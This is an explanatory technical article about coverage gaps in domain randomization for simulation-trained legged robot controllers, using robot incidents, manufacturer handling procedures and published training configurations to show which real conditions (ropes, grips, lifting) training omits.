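# Coverage limits of domain randomization for legged robot controllers

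## How walking controllers are trained in simulation

A legged robot stays upright because a controller adjusts its joints many times a second. On most recent two-legged and four-legged robots, that controller is a policy, a neural network that turns sensor readings into joint commands. Engineers usually train the policy by trial and error in a physics simulator, then copy it onto the real robot.

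The trial-and-error method is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it collects more of a numerical reward. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) says developers train in simulation first because the method commonly needs a very large number of attempts. *Sim-to-Real* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives two more practical reasons: a fall can damage the hardware, and it is hard to put a real robot back on its feet automatically for the next attempt.

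Foot grip, limb weight and motor strength in a simulator all differ slightly from those of the real robot, so a policy that fits one exact simulation may fail on the hardware. Developers usually address this with domain randomization, drawing values for such properties at random during training so that the policy has to work across all of them.

How far this helps depends on what the training contains. The training distribution is the set of situations that occur in training, together with how often each occurs. Coverage is the extent to which that distribution includes the conditions of real use, and a coverage gap is a condition of real use that training never or almost never produced. For walking robots, the usual gaps are ordinary events, such as a person grabbing the robot by the arm or carrying it, a crane lifting it off its feet, or a cable catching its leg. Training usually lacks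 these events because of how a training run works.

### The training loop

*GaitSpan* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical setup to teach humanoid robots to walk, jog and run. One of the robots is the Unitree G1, whose fuller version has 29 motorized joints.

The policy receives an observation fifty times a second. It contains the torso's rotation speed, the direction of gravity relative to the torso, the angle and speed of every joint, the policy's own previous output, the velocity the operator has requested, and a clock signal that repeats with each stride. For a robot with 29 joints, this is just under a hundred numbers. Most of these are proprioceptive, meaning they measure the robot's own joints, orientation and rotation without cameras. None measures outside forces, so a pull on the robot's arm shows up only indirectly, in joints that are out of position and a torso that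 starts to turn.

The policy's output is a target angle for each joint. A simple formula, the proportional-derivative (PD) controller, turns each target into a torque:

$$\tau = k_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - k_d\,\dot{q}$$

Here $q$ is the joint's current angle, $\dot{q}$ is its velocity, and $k_p$ and $k_d$ are fixed gains. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards the target, and the second like a damper that resists motion. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) lists $k_p = 150$ and $k_d = 4$ for the G1's knee. With the knee at rest and the target 0.1 radians away (about six degrees), the torque is 15 newton-metres. If the knee is instead moving towards the target at one radian per second from the same angle, the damping term reduces the torque to 11 newton-metres.

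The same formula applies when something outside the robot holds a joint. If a person keeps the knee from moving, the difference between its target and actual angles remains, and so does the torque. If the policy then shifts the target further, the torque rises again, up to the motor's limit. Whether the policy does this depends on its training, and a policy trained without held joints has not learned a specific response to them.

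The simulator then applies the torques and computes the robot's motion over a short interval. Lin and colleagues run four physics steps of five milliseconds each after every policy output.

*mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes what its open-source training software does after that. The program first checks the terminations, the rules that end an attempt early, for instance because a forbidden part of the body has touched something. It then computes the reward and returns robots whose attempt has ended to a starting state (the reset). Next, it issues new velocity commands where they are due, applies any scheduled disturbance, such as a brief push (usually a sudden change in the robot's velocity), and assembles the next observation.

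The reward is a weighted sum of many terms. Lin and colleagues give a weight of 3.0 to matching the commanded forward and sideways velocity and 0.2 to staying in the episode. They subtract points for abrupt changes in the policy's output, a tilted torso, or feet that come too close together. An episode is one simulated run from a starting state to a time limit or a termination. In their setup, it lasts at most 20 seconds, or 1,000 policy outputs.

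All this happens in 4,096 copies of the robot at once. If every copy completes its 20 seconds, one round of episodes yields almost 23 hours of simulated movement. The learning algorithm uses these records to adjust the network's weights to increase the reward, and the loop repeats, for 50,000 training iterations in the G1's case. These figures are common. *VICAR* (2026), which trains the G1 to imitate people in videos, uses the same number of copies and the same two rates.

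In Zakka and colleagues' software, all copies share one set of model parameters by default. A parameter gets separate values for each copy only when a randomization rule changes it, so anything the developer didn't think to vary has the same value in all 4,096 copies.

### The objective of domain randomization

In ordinary reinforcement learning the aim is to maximize the expected return, the total reward over an episode, in one fixed environment. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, write the aim of domain randomization as the same quantity with one more average around it:

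$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $\xi$ is the list of simulator parameters, such as masses, friction coefficients and delays. The developer chooses the distribution $p(\xi)$, often by giving each parameter a range of possible values. The inner average is over the possible courses $\tau$ of an episode with those parameters. The reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ is $r(s_t, a_t)$, and $\gamma$, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count a little less.

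Because the objective is an average, rare conditions have little influence on it. A parameter value that comes up in one episode out of a thousand has a thousandth of the weight, so a policy that fails there can still score well. A value that never comes up has no weight. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes the purpose of domain randomization as making the distribution broad enough for the real world to fall within its support, the set of conditions that training can produce. Chen and colleagues proved in 2021 that a policy can transfer from randomized simulations without any real-world data, but the survey *World Models* (2026) notes that this guarantee also depends on conditions on coverage.

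Developers differ on when to draw the values. According to Muratore and colleagues, the most common choice is once per episode, though nobody has rigorously justified it. Redrawing at every time step would greatly increase the variance and can produce nonsensical results. For example, if the cubes in a stack change size mid-simulation, they lose contact or overlap. The *Domain randomization* page of the documentation for the simulator Genesis World recommends setting friction, mass and motor gains once for the whole run, so that each simulated copy of the robot is slightly different, and redrawing only commands and starting states for each episode.

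Muratore and colleagues trace domain randomization to 1995, when Jakobi and others added random noise to simulated sensors and motors and achieved what was arguably the first transfer of a learned controller from simulation to a robot. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) used the present name in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, for a method of training on camera images. They trained an object detector on rendered scenes with random, unrealistic textures, reasoning that with enough variety the real world might look like "just another variation". The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, varied 95 physics parameters for a robot arm that pushed a puck across a table. In 2018, Tan and colleagues got a small four-legged robot, the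 Minitaur, to trot and gallop. They combined randomization with system identification, which means measuring the real robot to find the simulator values that match it. As part of this, they took a Minitaur apart and weighed the pieces.

Some of the enthusiasm for these early results has since needed correcting. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) reported that, for a four-legged robot, the common practice of randomizing dynamics often made a negligible difference to robustness, and recommended varying only the parameters to which the behaviour is sensitive. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, still count dynamics randomization among the most widely used ways to transfer a policy from simulation to reality, and *Chasing Autonomy* (2026) found random friction and motor gains very helpful for transferring a fast running policy to a real humanoid. This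 is compatible with the 2020 result, since a sprinting humanoid may well be sensitive to variations that a walking quadruped tolerates.

### Drawn parameters and visited states

A developer draws parameters. What the policy learns from, however, is states: the positions and velocities of all the parts of the robot, and of its surroundings where they matter. Except for the starting state, nobody draws these. They come out of the loop. Ha and colleagues write the probability of a whole episode as a product, which with the simulator parameters $\xi$ added reads:

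$$p(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; p_\xi(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The parameters $\xi$ appear only in the last factor, which describes the physics. Where the robot ends up depends just as much on the starting state $s_0$, the policy $\pi_\theta$, outside forces, and terminations. In this notation, outside forces and terminations are part of the environment's rules.

Two running projects from 2026 show how the robot's starting state affects training. The policy in *Chasing Autonomy* covers only running speeds and never starts from standing, so its developers started 40 percent of the simulated copies in a pose from their fastest walking gait to teach the policy to change from walking to running. In *Push the Limit*, which trains a full-size humanoid to sprint, 20 percent of resets put the robot partway through a reference motion, because early training would otherwise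 not include high speeds. Both projects changed which states occur in training without changing the ranges for friction and mass.

Ending episodes early removes states from the training data. Tan and colleagues ended an episode as soon as the Minitaur's body tilted by more than 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, so the policy got no practice beyond that angle. The policy also affects which states appear in the data. An untrained network falls almost at once, so its data is full of falls. Late in training, a competent policy hardly ever falls and nearly all the data is steady walking, even though $p(\xi)$ has not changed.

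Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a simulator can also reset objects to exact positions with preset velocities, which reality does not allow, so the mix of states and actions in simulation differs from that of real use. To account for this, they define the gap in dynamics as the difference between simulated and real physics, averaged over the states and actions that occur on the real system. A simulator that is accurate for walking may thus have a small gap for a robot that only walks, and a large one for the same robot in a warehouse where people lift it several times a day.

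A long list of randomized parameters is therefore weak evidence of coverage. A training run can vary a hundred quantities while the robot spends almost all of it upright, with its feet on the ground and nothing touching the rest of its body. States outside normal standing and walking (off-nominal states), such as lying, hanging or having a limb trapped, occur only if something in the simulation causes them.

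### Narrow ranges and missing elements

Coverage gaps have two causes, which need different fixes. The simulation may vary the relevant quantity too little, or it may contain nothing that could produce the missing condition.

Commanded speed is one example of a range that can be too narrow. Lin and colleagues began with a policy trained to walk at commands of up to 1 metre per second. When they commanded 1.5 metres per second, it kept much the same stepping pattern and missed the commanded speed by a wide margin. The simulation could produce all the speeds in question, so developers can widen the range by changing a number, but this may not be enough. Policies that Lin and colleagues trained from scratch on the whole span of speeds lost accuracy at the fast end. Largely because of that difficulty, they propose a method that keeps the walking policy frozen and builds on it.

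Varying friction in simulation does not cover the case of a hand gripping the robot's arm. In the standard model, friction at a contact can resist sliding with a force of at most $\mu N$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $N$ is the force that presses the two surfaces together. In a simulation that contains only a robot and a floor, the forearm of a walking robot touches nothing, so $N$ is zero there and $\mu N$ is zero for every value of $\mu$. The example in the Genesis World documentation multiplies the friction of every body part of a four-legged robot by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, including parts that touch nothing during a normal walk. Widening that range tenfold would have no effect on those parts.

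Varying mass, motor gains or sensor noise, alone or in combination, does not simulate a grip on the robot's arm. That requires a second body in contact with the arm, or at least an external force that lasts for seconds, can pull in any direction and follows the arm as it moves. Developers have to add this body or force to the simulation before they can choose a range over which to vary it.

Aljalbout and colleagues similarly distinguish errors caused by what a simulator models or leaves out from errors caused by wrong parameter values. *World Models* likewise objects that domain randomization in general varies parameters inside a fixed physics engine, whose built-in assumptions, such as perfectly rigid bodies, may be false. Simulations model people particularly poorly. Aljalbout and colleagues write that when simulations include people at all, they are usually simplified agents with predefined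 movements and basic reactions.

Some conditions are borderline. Lin and colleagues add up to 1.5 kilograms to the simulated torso, which reasonably approximates a small battery bolted to the robot's back. A bag of the same weight on a strap also swings and pulls sideways, which extra torso mass doesn't reproduce. Any real condition can be classified by whether producing it in the training setup requires changing a number or adding a new body, force or attachment.

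A coverage gap also does not prove that the robot will fail. The arm policies of Peng and colleagues coped with physics that differed significantly from anything in their training, and Lin and colleagues' humanoids walked on real sand after training only on flat and mildly uneven ground. Sand is arguably a missing element, since rigid simulated ground does not give way underfoot. But a foot that sinks a little still carries the robot's weight, so how the policy learned to balance and step still applies. It may not apply at all to a robot hanging from a crane, so success on sand gives little reason to expect success there.

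Adding a missing element to the simulation, such as a hand that pulls on the robot, means choosing how widely to vary it. The hand's strength, direction of pull, grip location and hold time can each vary too little. If a policy has met only gentle one-second tugs at the wrist, its training does not cover a person who holds on to the elbow for half a minute.

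## List the conditions the robot will meet

Someone has to list the hands, ropes and loads the robot will meet before developers can decide which to simulate. It is best to write this list before opening the training configuration. Anyone who starts from configuration entries such as friction, mass and pushes will tend to overlook real conditions that fit none of them.

Most of the list can come from filmed incidents and from the handling that every robot goes through between unboxing and starting work. The cause of an incident is often disputed, but the incident can still inform the list. If the footage shows people or equipment putting a running robot into some physical situation, that situation occurs in real use, whatever made the robot move as it did. The cause matters when someone claims that a coverage gap produced the failure, so it helps to record separately what the footage shows,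 who explained it, and what remains unknown about the controller.

### The H1 on a crane, May 2025

A video that spread in early May 2025 shows an H1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, attached to a crane in what looks like a factory. The H1 is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 47 kilograms. Two men are watching the robot when it begins to flail its arms and legs, knocks over equipment and forces them back (Ngo, 2025, *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?*).

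Reports differ on how the incident ended. According to Boing Boing, one worker pulled the crane back and the robot stopped moving once it hung in the air. In heise online's *Malfunction*, an engineer repositioned the suspension, which had slipped, and switched the robot off. If Boing Boing's description is right, the robot's feet were probably on the floor while it thrashed, so the rope was holding it without lifting it clear, which is a different condition from hanging free.

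The most repeated explanation is that a tether at the robot's head disturbed its balance, and the controller responded as if the robot were falling. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* traces this explanation to a YouTube channel called Chris Wabs. New Atlas also thought it possible that the workers had run a program that misfired, and had no confirmation of either account from Unitree. heise online considered a coding error likely. Knutsson's *'CyberGuy': Humanoid robot malfunctions, sparks viral panic* says "investigators concluded" that the tether was the cause, but names no investigator, so it adds no evidence to the YouTube version.

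The tether account is mechanically plausible. A rope can hold the torso at an angle the policy cannot correct, and the policy may then keep issuing corrections. But none of these reports establishes whether the H1 was running a trained policy, what command it had received, or how hard the rope was pulling. Ordinary software faults can also make this robot move oddly on a frame. The German robotics firm MYBOTSHOP warns in its guide *Unitree H1 · Humanoid* that the built-in motion controller keeps sending commands in the background. If a developer starts custom code before switching the robot to its development mode, the H1 can jitter, and domain randomization would not fix that fault.

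The entry for the list is a rope attached high on the body that takes some or all of the robot's weight while a controller runs. "Some or all" covers a wide span. If the robot stands still and the rope pulls straight up with tension $T$, the load on the feet is

$$N = mg - T$$

where $m$ is the robot's mass and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For the H1, $mg$ is about 460 newtons, so $N$ can be anything from 460 newtons with a slack rope to zero when the robot hangs free. Grip falls along with it. With a friction coefficient of 0.6, the feet of a free-standing H1 can resist about 276 newtons of sideways force before they slide. With half the weight on the rope they can resist only 138, even though the floor and the soles are the same.

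### DeREK, July 2025

On 19 July 2025, Cix Liv, who runs the San Francisco robot-fighting company REK, posted a clip of a humanoid the company calls DeREK. The robot hangs from a crane and thrashes until the crane collapses. Futurism took it for a G1, Unitree's smaller humanoid, but Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, identifies it as an H1.

Liv blamed human error, saying "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". This is better evidence than anything on the factory video because it comes from someone who was in the room and named the kind of controller. In a later Futurism article, the journalist Ashlee Vance, who interviewed Liv, adds that the robot could not rely on its usual means of staying stable. Dynamic Business' *How a humanoid robot had a meltdown during lab testing session* describes a feedback loop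 in the balance system, but that is the outlet's reading of Liv's sentence.

The reading is still reasonable. A policy trained only on the ground has learned how the torso moves when a foot presses on the floor. In the air, the same leg movement meets no resistance, and the torso turns differently or swings on the rope. This unexpected motion enters the next observation a fiftieth of a second later, and the policy corrects again. The typical observation described earlier does not measure whether the feet are touching anything.

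Liv didn't explain which policy the team ran, who trained it, or whether the robot was off the ground in any training episode. Ngo also points out that nobody had independently verified the clip and that some viewers suspected a publicity stunt. Liv had asked people to make the clip go viral to pay for repairs, and later told a commenter that the robot still walked. DeREK is probably an example of a coverage gap, but this conclusion rests on one person's account.

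The condition itself can be listed without that caution. Futurism's later article describes four of REK's robots hanging from frames in the company's warehouse. Whenever robots hang between sessions, an operator can start the wrong program on any of them.

### The dancing robot in Cupertino, March 2026

In March 2026, people shared a video of a humanoid robot dancing at a branch of the hot pot chain Haidilao in Cupertino, California. Ngo (2026), in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao*, dates the event to a few weeks earlier. The robot appears to be an X2 from the Chinese company AgiBot, according to The American Bazaar.

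The robot danced too close to a table, and its hands hit the tabletop, sending chopsticks and sauce flying. One employee grabbed it from behind while trying to open the control app on a phone. Two more joined in, and all three had to duck under its arms. *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant*, from the local television station KTVU, reports that the robot kept marching in place while the three held it. Staff eventually deactivated it, and it froze in the middle of a move.

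The accounts of the cause conflict:

- An employee told The Mercury News that someone had "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space", and called it human error. The Daily Beast's *Restaurant Staff Struggle to Restrain Dancing Robot Causing Dining Room Chaos* relays the remark.
- Haidilao told NBC News that staff had brought the robot closer to a table at a guest's request and that the limited space affected its movement, as Min (2026), in *Dancing robot performance goes awry, sending plates and chopsticks flying*, reports. The company denied any malfunction and described the movements as preprogrammed, according to eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*.
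- Boran, in *The robot didn't go rogue*, attributes to Haidilao the further detail that the robot was in "celebration mode".

In all of these accounts, the robot had too little room, but they differ on whether anyone made a mistake with the controls. "Celebration mode" may be the company's name for the employee's "crazy dance", or the routine that staff meant to start.

The video shows people restraining an operating robot, but it does not establish that a training gap caused the motion. The employee and the company both say the robot was performing a dance that someone had started. A robot with a policy trained on every kind of grip could have hit the same table if staff had started the same dance in the same spot. The reports also do not establish whether the X2 uses a trained policy to balance while it dances. The marching could have been the next part of the routine or steps to keep its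 balance while three people pulled on it. Only balancing steps would reveal something about how the controller responds to being held.

AgiBot had anticipated part of this, as its *User Manual X2* advises against operating the robot in cramped or crowded places. Its *Startup Guide* states that the X2 keeps its balance under "slight pushes" in its stable standing mode. Three adults holding on to the robot is a much larger disturbance, and it happened unplanned in a restaurant.

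### Checking incident reports

Public incident databases are useful for finding cases but poor evidence about causes. The OECD's database, for example, uses AI-generated summaries. Its entry *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California* calls the Cupertino event a malfunction despite the company's denial. For the factory H1, its *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) gives the "auto-correction system" as the cause, which neither Boing Boing nor heise online mentions.

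Some clips should be left out. In one from a Russian electronics shop, a man shoves a humanoid, which then takes up a fighting stance and kicks at him until an employee blocks it. The clip is probably staged, according to Tom's Guide's *Humanoid robot fights back after man pushes it in store*, because the shop posts other comic videos of the same robot. A shove from a customer can still go on the list, since it may happen whether or not there is a video of it.

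### Ordinary handling

Manuals are in some ways a better source than incidents because they describe what every owner has to do and where people touch the robot. They also show that a humanoid can spend the first minutes of a session held by a rope or a person.

Unitree's *G1 User Manual* describes a hanging start, in which the robot hangs from a rope threaded through buckles on both shoulders. The operator lifts the 35-kilogram robot off the ground, powers it on, and later lowers it until its feet touch. The operator then starts the motion program, the robot begins to step in place, and the operator releases the hook only once the robot's movement has settled. On every hanging start, the robot therefore steps for a short time with the rope attached. If the operator has lowered it too little, the rope still carries some of its weight.

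AgiBot's stricter procedure for the X2 requires the operator to lower the robot until the rope is slack, with some length to spare, before switching on the active balancing mode. A slack rope exerts almost no force, but it can snap taut if the robot steps away or starts to fall. Two robots that both start from a frame may therefore need separate entries in the list.

When a robot starts from a chair, a person can support it instead of a rope. AgiBot requires an operator to pull on a handle at the X2's back while it stands up. For the H1, MYBOTSHOP's *H1 User Manual* requires a rope or rear bracket to support the robot throughout the stand-up. MYBOTSHOP's *R1 User Manual* warns that the R1, another Unitree humanoid, cannot balance itself while getting up, and that the operator must not let go until the robot has confirmed its normal control mode.

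Some of this handling happens when no policy is running. AgiBot describes the X2's preparatory stance as position control, in which the motors hold set joint angles. A person may be supporting the robot before any balancing controller runs, and a policy that starts afterwards doesn't need training on that earlier support. The list should record which controller is active for every entry. It should also have a separate entry for the moment of switching, because someone may already have a hand on the robot's back when the new policy starts.

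Carrying a legged robot does not involve the policy if the power is off. Boston Dynamics' *Safe Handling for Spot* calls for two people to lift the four-legged robot, by the handles at its hips when it is sitting or by the lower legs when it is on its back. Rainbow Robotics' *Handling and Transportation* also requires two people for the four-legged RBQ, and tells them to turn the power off first because moving legs can injure them. Unitree has owners pack the G1 by hanging it upright, folding its legs and lowering it into its box.

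People do not always turn the power off, however, and manufacturers' warnings suggest what may happen then. Unitree's *GO1 User Manual* (2021) tells owners of the small four-legged robot not to lift it once it is in sport mode, because it may act unpredictably and cause damage or injury. Unitree's *Go2 User Manual* (2023) extends the warning to any time after power-up. Neither passage mentions training, so the warnings do not prove a coverage gap, but they are good evidence that Unitree expects people to pick up a running robot. Prohibitions in general are worth copying into the list. For example, the G1 manual forbids touching the robot while it moves, which bystanders and worried staff are likely to do.

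Developers also use the frame to catch falls. heise online describes hanging a robot from one during tests as common practice, to keep it from tipping over and breaking. Unitree's *Guidelines for Installation and Use of Protective Brackets/ Ropes* warns that using the emergency stop without the rope and frame will seriously damage the robot. Catching a robot loads the rope much more than hanging does. If the robot drops freely through a slack length $h$ and the rope then stops it over a distance $d$, the average force during the stop is

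$$F = mg\left(1 + \frac{h}{d}\right)$$

A G1 that falls 10 centimetres and stops within another 5 centimetres pulls on the rope with about 1,030 newtons, three times its weight. Unless something has switched the policy off, the robot then hangs with its feet in the air and the policy still running, as Liv described. A fall test can produce both conditions, the jolt from the rope and the hanging, within a second, and the list should include both.

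People steer robots by hand when the remote control is too slow or the robot is heading somewhere it shouldn't. The employee in Cupertino tried to pull the X2 away from the table. At a festival in China in February 2025, security staff pulled back an H1 that had moved towards the crowd, according to heise online and Boing Boing. Boing Boing also describes handlers lifting a G1 to its feet after it fell at the start line of a half-marathon in Beijing. In AgiBot's guide, "push-to-walk" refers to pushing the joystick, not to steering the robot by hand.

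The final source is the site itself. Someone can follow the robot through a working day, from storage to shutdown, and write down each time a person, rope or object touches it. Outdoor work adds conditions such as a leg caught in forest undergrowth. Recording how often each condition occurs also helps set priorities. A robot that starts from a frame twice a day meets that condition about 500 times in a working year, while a customer may grab its arm only once. The rare event can still be more dangerous, so frequency shouldn't be the only factor.

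### Describing each condition physically

Four physical properties describe a condition more usefully than labels such as "handling" or "restraint", which are too vague to check against a simulation. The first is where the force acts, which determines how it turns the body. A pull at the shoulder tips a standing robot more than the same pull at the hip. The second is duration, which separates a push from a sustained force. The third is the load on the feet, which indicates how much of what the policy learned about balancing can still apply. The fourth is whether the other party reacts. A rope's tension depends only on how the rope stretches and moves, whereas a person may tighten their grip, change hands or let go when the robot struggles.

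The durations below are rough estimates, to be replaced with times measured on site. Each row assumes that a controller is running.

| Condition | Where the force acts | How long it lasts | Do the feet bear weight? | Does the other party react? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging from a frame or crane | Shoulders or head | Seconds to many minutes | No | No, unless someone moves the hoist |
| Lowering to the floor at start-up | Shoulders | Several seconds | Partly, and increasingly | Yes, the operator adjusts the rope |
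| Walking under a slack safety rope | Shoulders, when the rope goes taut | Fractions of a second at a time | Yes, less during a tug | No |
| Rope catching a fall | Shoulders | Under a second, followed by hanging | Little or none | No |
| Operator supporting a stand-up from a chair | Upper back | Several seconds | Partly, the chair takes the rest at first | Yes |
| One or two people lifting or carrying the robot | Torso, hip handles or legs | Seconds to minutes | No | Yes |
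| Handlers helping a fallen robot up | Arms, shoulders or torso | Several seconds | Partly | Yes |
| One person steering or pulling the robot away | Back, shoulder or arm | Seconds | Yes | Yes |
| Several people restraining the robot | Torso and arms, at several points | Seconds to minutes | Yes, but unevenly | Yes, each person separately |
| Shove from a bystander | Torso or shoulder | Under a second | Yes | Possibly, with another shove |
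| Arm striking a table | Hand or forearm | Fractions of a second, repeatedly | Yes | No, though the table may shift |
| Leg caught in a cable or undergrowth | Foot or shin | Until it comes free | Yes, mostly on the other feet | No |

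## Check what a training configuration varies

Once the list of real conditions is written, a reader can compare it with what the training varies. Papers usually summarize the randomized quantities in a table, often in an appendix, while the code contains the full settings. In either place, the details to look for are the quantity, the part of the robot or ground it applies to, the range, and how often the simulator draws a new value.

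An example in mjlab's documentation includes all of these. It varies the friction of the robot's feet from 0.3 to 1.2, drawing a new value for each episode. It also specifies an operation, which determines how the simulator applies the value, for example by replacing the original friction coefficient or multiplying it. If the original is 0.5 and the drawn value is 0.7, replacing gives 0.7 and multiplying gives 0.35.

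### Five configurations compared

Three of the configurations below come from research projects. *SSR* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained the AgiBot X2, apparently the same model as in the Cupertino video, to climb stairs and cross gaps using a depth camera. *JEPLO* (Yuan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained Unitree's four-legged Go2 to cross boxes and stairs using a laser scanner. *Unified Locomotion Transformer with Simultaneous Sim-to-Real Transfer for Quadrupeds* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a four-legged robot to walk without cameras.

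The other two are default settings, which many developers start from. A Japanese guide, *環境設定パラメータ(velocity_env_cfg.py)*, reproduces the defaults in Unitree's training code for a four-legged robot. *legged_robot_config.py* documents the defaults of LeggedGym-Ex, a code base that works with several simulators.

In the table, "not listed" means the published description has no such entry. "Off" means the code has the entry but disables it by default.

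| Quantity | Yu and colleagues, X2 | Yuan and colleagues, Go2 | Liu and colleagues | Unitree default | LeggedGym-Ex default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0.2 to 1.25 | 0 to 2.0 | Original × 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.3 to 1.2 | 0.5 to 1.25 |
| Restitution (bounciness) | Not listed | 0 to 0.5 | Not listed | 0 to 0.15 | Off |
| Mass added to the torso | −2 to 12.5 kg | −2 to 5 kg | 0 to 5 kg | −1 to 3 kg | −1 to 1 kg |
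| Shift of the centre of mass | Up to 10 cm | Up to 3 cm | Up to 10 cm | Not listed | Up to 1 cm |
| Motor strength | × 0.8 to 1.2 | Not listed | × 0.9 to 1.1 | Not listed | Not listed |
| PD gains | × 0.9 to 1.1 | × 0.7 to 1.3 | × 0.9 to 1.1 | Not listed | Off |
| Delay before an action takes effect | 0 to 40 ms | 0 to 20 ms | 0 to 15 ms | Not listed | Off |
| Noise in joint speed readings | Not listed | ±0.2 rad/s | Not listed | ±1.5 rad/s | ±0.5 rad/s |
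| Pushes | Up to 0.4 m/s, every 12 s | Up to 0.4 m/s, every 4 s | Up to 1 m/s, interval not listed | Up to 0.5 m/s, every 5 to 10 s | Up to 1 m/s, every 15 s |
| Forward speed command | −1 to 1.2 m/s | 0, or 0.5 to 1 m/s either way | −0.5 to 0.5 m/s | −1 to 1 m/s | −1 to 1 m/s |
| Ground | Slopes, stairs, obstacles, gaps, platforms | Rough ground, obstacles, boxes, steps, stairs | Slopes, stairs, obstacles | Flat | Flat |

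All five vary much the same quantities, and the only outside disturbance in any column is a push.

### Ground contact and mass

The friction entry represents uncertainty about the floor. LeggedGym-Ex's *Domain Randomization Tuning Guide* gives coefficients of about 0.2 for polished floors, 0.6 to 0.8 for rubber on wood, 0.8 to 1.0 for rubber on concrete, and 1.5 for rough terrain. By these figures, LeggedGym-Ex's default range excludes polished floors. The range used by Yu and colleagues just includes them, but friction is drawn uniformly, so only about one draw in ten falls below 0.3. Liu and colleagues' numerically narrower range multiplies an original coefficient, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

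Restitution is the speed at which two surfaces separate divided by the speed at which they met. At a restitution of 0.5, a foot that hits the floor at 1 metre per second rebounds at half that speed. Most real surfaces have a restitution below 0.3, according to LeggedGym-Ex, which recommends varying it mainly for gym floors and other springy surfaces.

The effect of randomizing a robot's contact properties depends on how the simulator combines them with the ground's. With Unitree's file, the simulator multiplies the robot's friction and restitution (bounciness) by those of the ground. The ground's friction is 1.0, so the robot's range of 0.3 to 1.2 applies unchanged. But the ground settings do not include restitution. If the simulator fills in zero, the product is zero for every draw, and randomizing the robot's restitution has no effect.

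Added mass represents different batteries, mounted sensors, and errors in the robot's computer model. Wide ranges also cover loads the robot carries. Yu and colleagues' range is skewed toward heavier robots, so the average simulated X2 has 5.25 kilograms of extra mass, and only about one in seven is within a kilogram of the standard mass. This range suits a robot that usually carries something.

The centre of mass is uncertain because cable routing and part placement differ from the design. On a 15-kilogram robot, a 1-centimetre shift changes the gravitational torque by about 1.5 newton-metres, and a 10-centimetre shift changes it by about 15.

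Liu and colleagues also vary gravity, from 9.41 to 10.21 metres per second squared. Gravity varies much less than that over the Earth's surface, so this range presumably stands in for other errors. An example in the documentation of UniLab, another training framework, goes down to 8.5. Weaker gravity reduces the load on the feet, as a supporting rope does, but even at 8.5 the reduction is only 13 percent.

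### Motors, delay and sensors

Motor strength and PD gains overlap because both represent errors in how the motors turn a target angle into torque. In the PD formula, multiplying both gains by 1.1 has the same effect as making the motor 10 percent stronger, at least below its torque limit. Yu and colleagues vary strength by up to 20 percent and gains by up to 10 percent in either direction. These ranges multiply, so the torque for a given joint error can be from 0.72 to 1.32 times its standard value.

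Delay represents the time taken by computation, communication and the motors' response. LeggedGym-Ex gives 20 to 50 milliseconds as typical for real systems. With a 40-millisecond delay, a torso tipping at one radian per second turns about two more degrees before a correction takes effect. The units need checking because a comment in LeggedGym-Ex's code gives delay in simulation steps, which last 5 milliseconds by default, while the accompanying text uses steps of 20 milliseconds. A delay of three steps could mean either 15 or 60 milliseconds.

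Sensor noise is a random error that the simulator adds to each reading. The range for joint speed in Unitree's file is more than seven times as wide as Yuan and colleagues' range for the same type of sensor. Noise that changes with each reading tends to average out, but a badly calibrated joint is off by the same amount every time. Yuan and colleagues vary calibration separately, shifting the zero position of the joints by up to 0.035 radians, or two degrees.

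Training configurations for policies that use cameras or laser scanners have additional entries for those sensors. Yu and colleagues move the camera by up to a centimetre and turn it by up to a degree. Yuan and colleagues also mask parts of the scanner's image with random circles and rectangles, adding an element that was missing from the simulation. They tested the effect of the masks on stairs in a second simulator. Their full system succeeded in 59 percent of attempts with a clear view and in about 60 percent with irregular blobs in the way. The success rate of a version trained without the masks fell from 34 percent with a clear view to 13 percent with the blobs.

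The masks helped more against some test patterns than others, and with one of the four, the full system dropped to 40 percent. This entry also matters for handling, because a person holding the robot may block its view.

### Terrain

Terrain entries specify shapes of ground, the dimensions of each, and often how much of the training area each takes up. The X2's training ground has five types:

- slopes of up to 20 degrees
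- stairs with steps 5 to 20 centimetres high and 25 to 40 centimetres deep
- separate obstacles 5 to 20 centimetres high
- gaps 10 to 80 centimetres wide
- platforms 5 to 40 centimetres high

Each type has 20 levels of difficulty, which a curriculum raises as the robot improves. This complicates an audit, because the hardest values in a table occur only if the policy progresses far enough. In Liu and colleagues' curriculum, a robot moves up a level when it earns 80 percent of the maximum reward for following its speed command, and down when it earns less than 25 percent. Training logs show which levels the robots reached.

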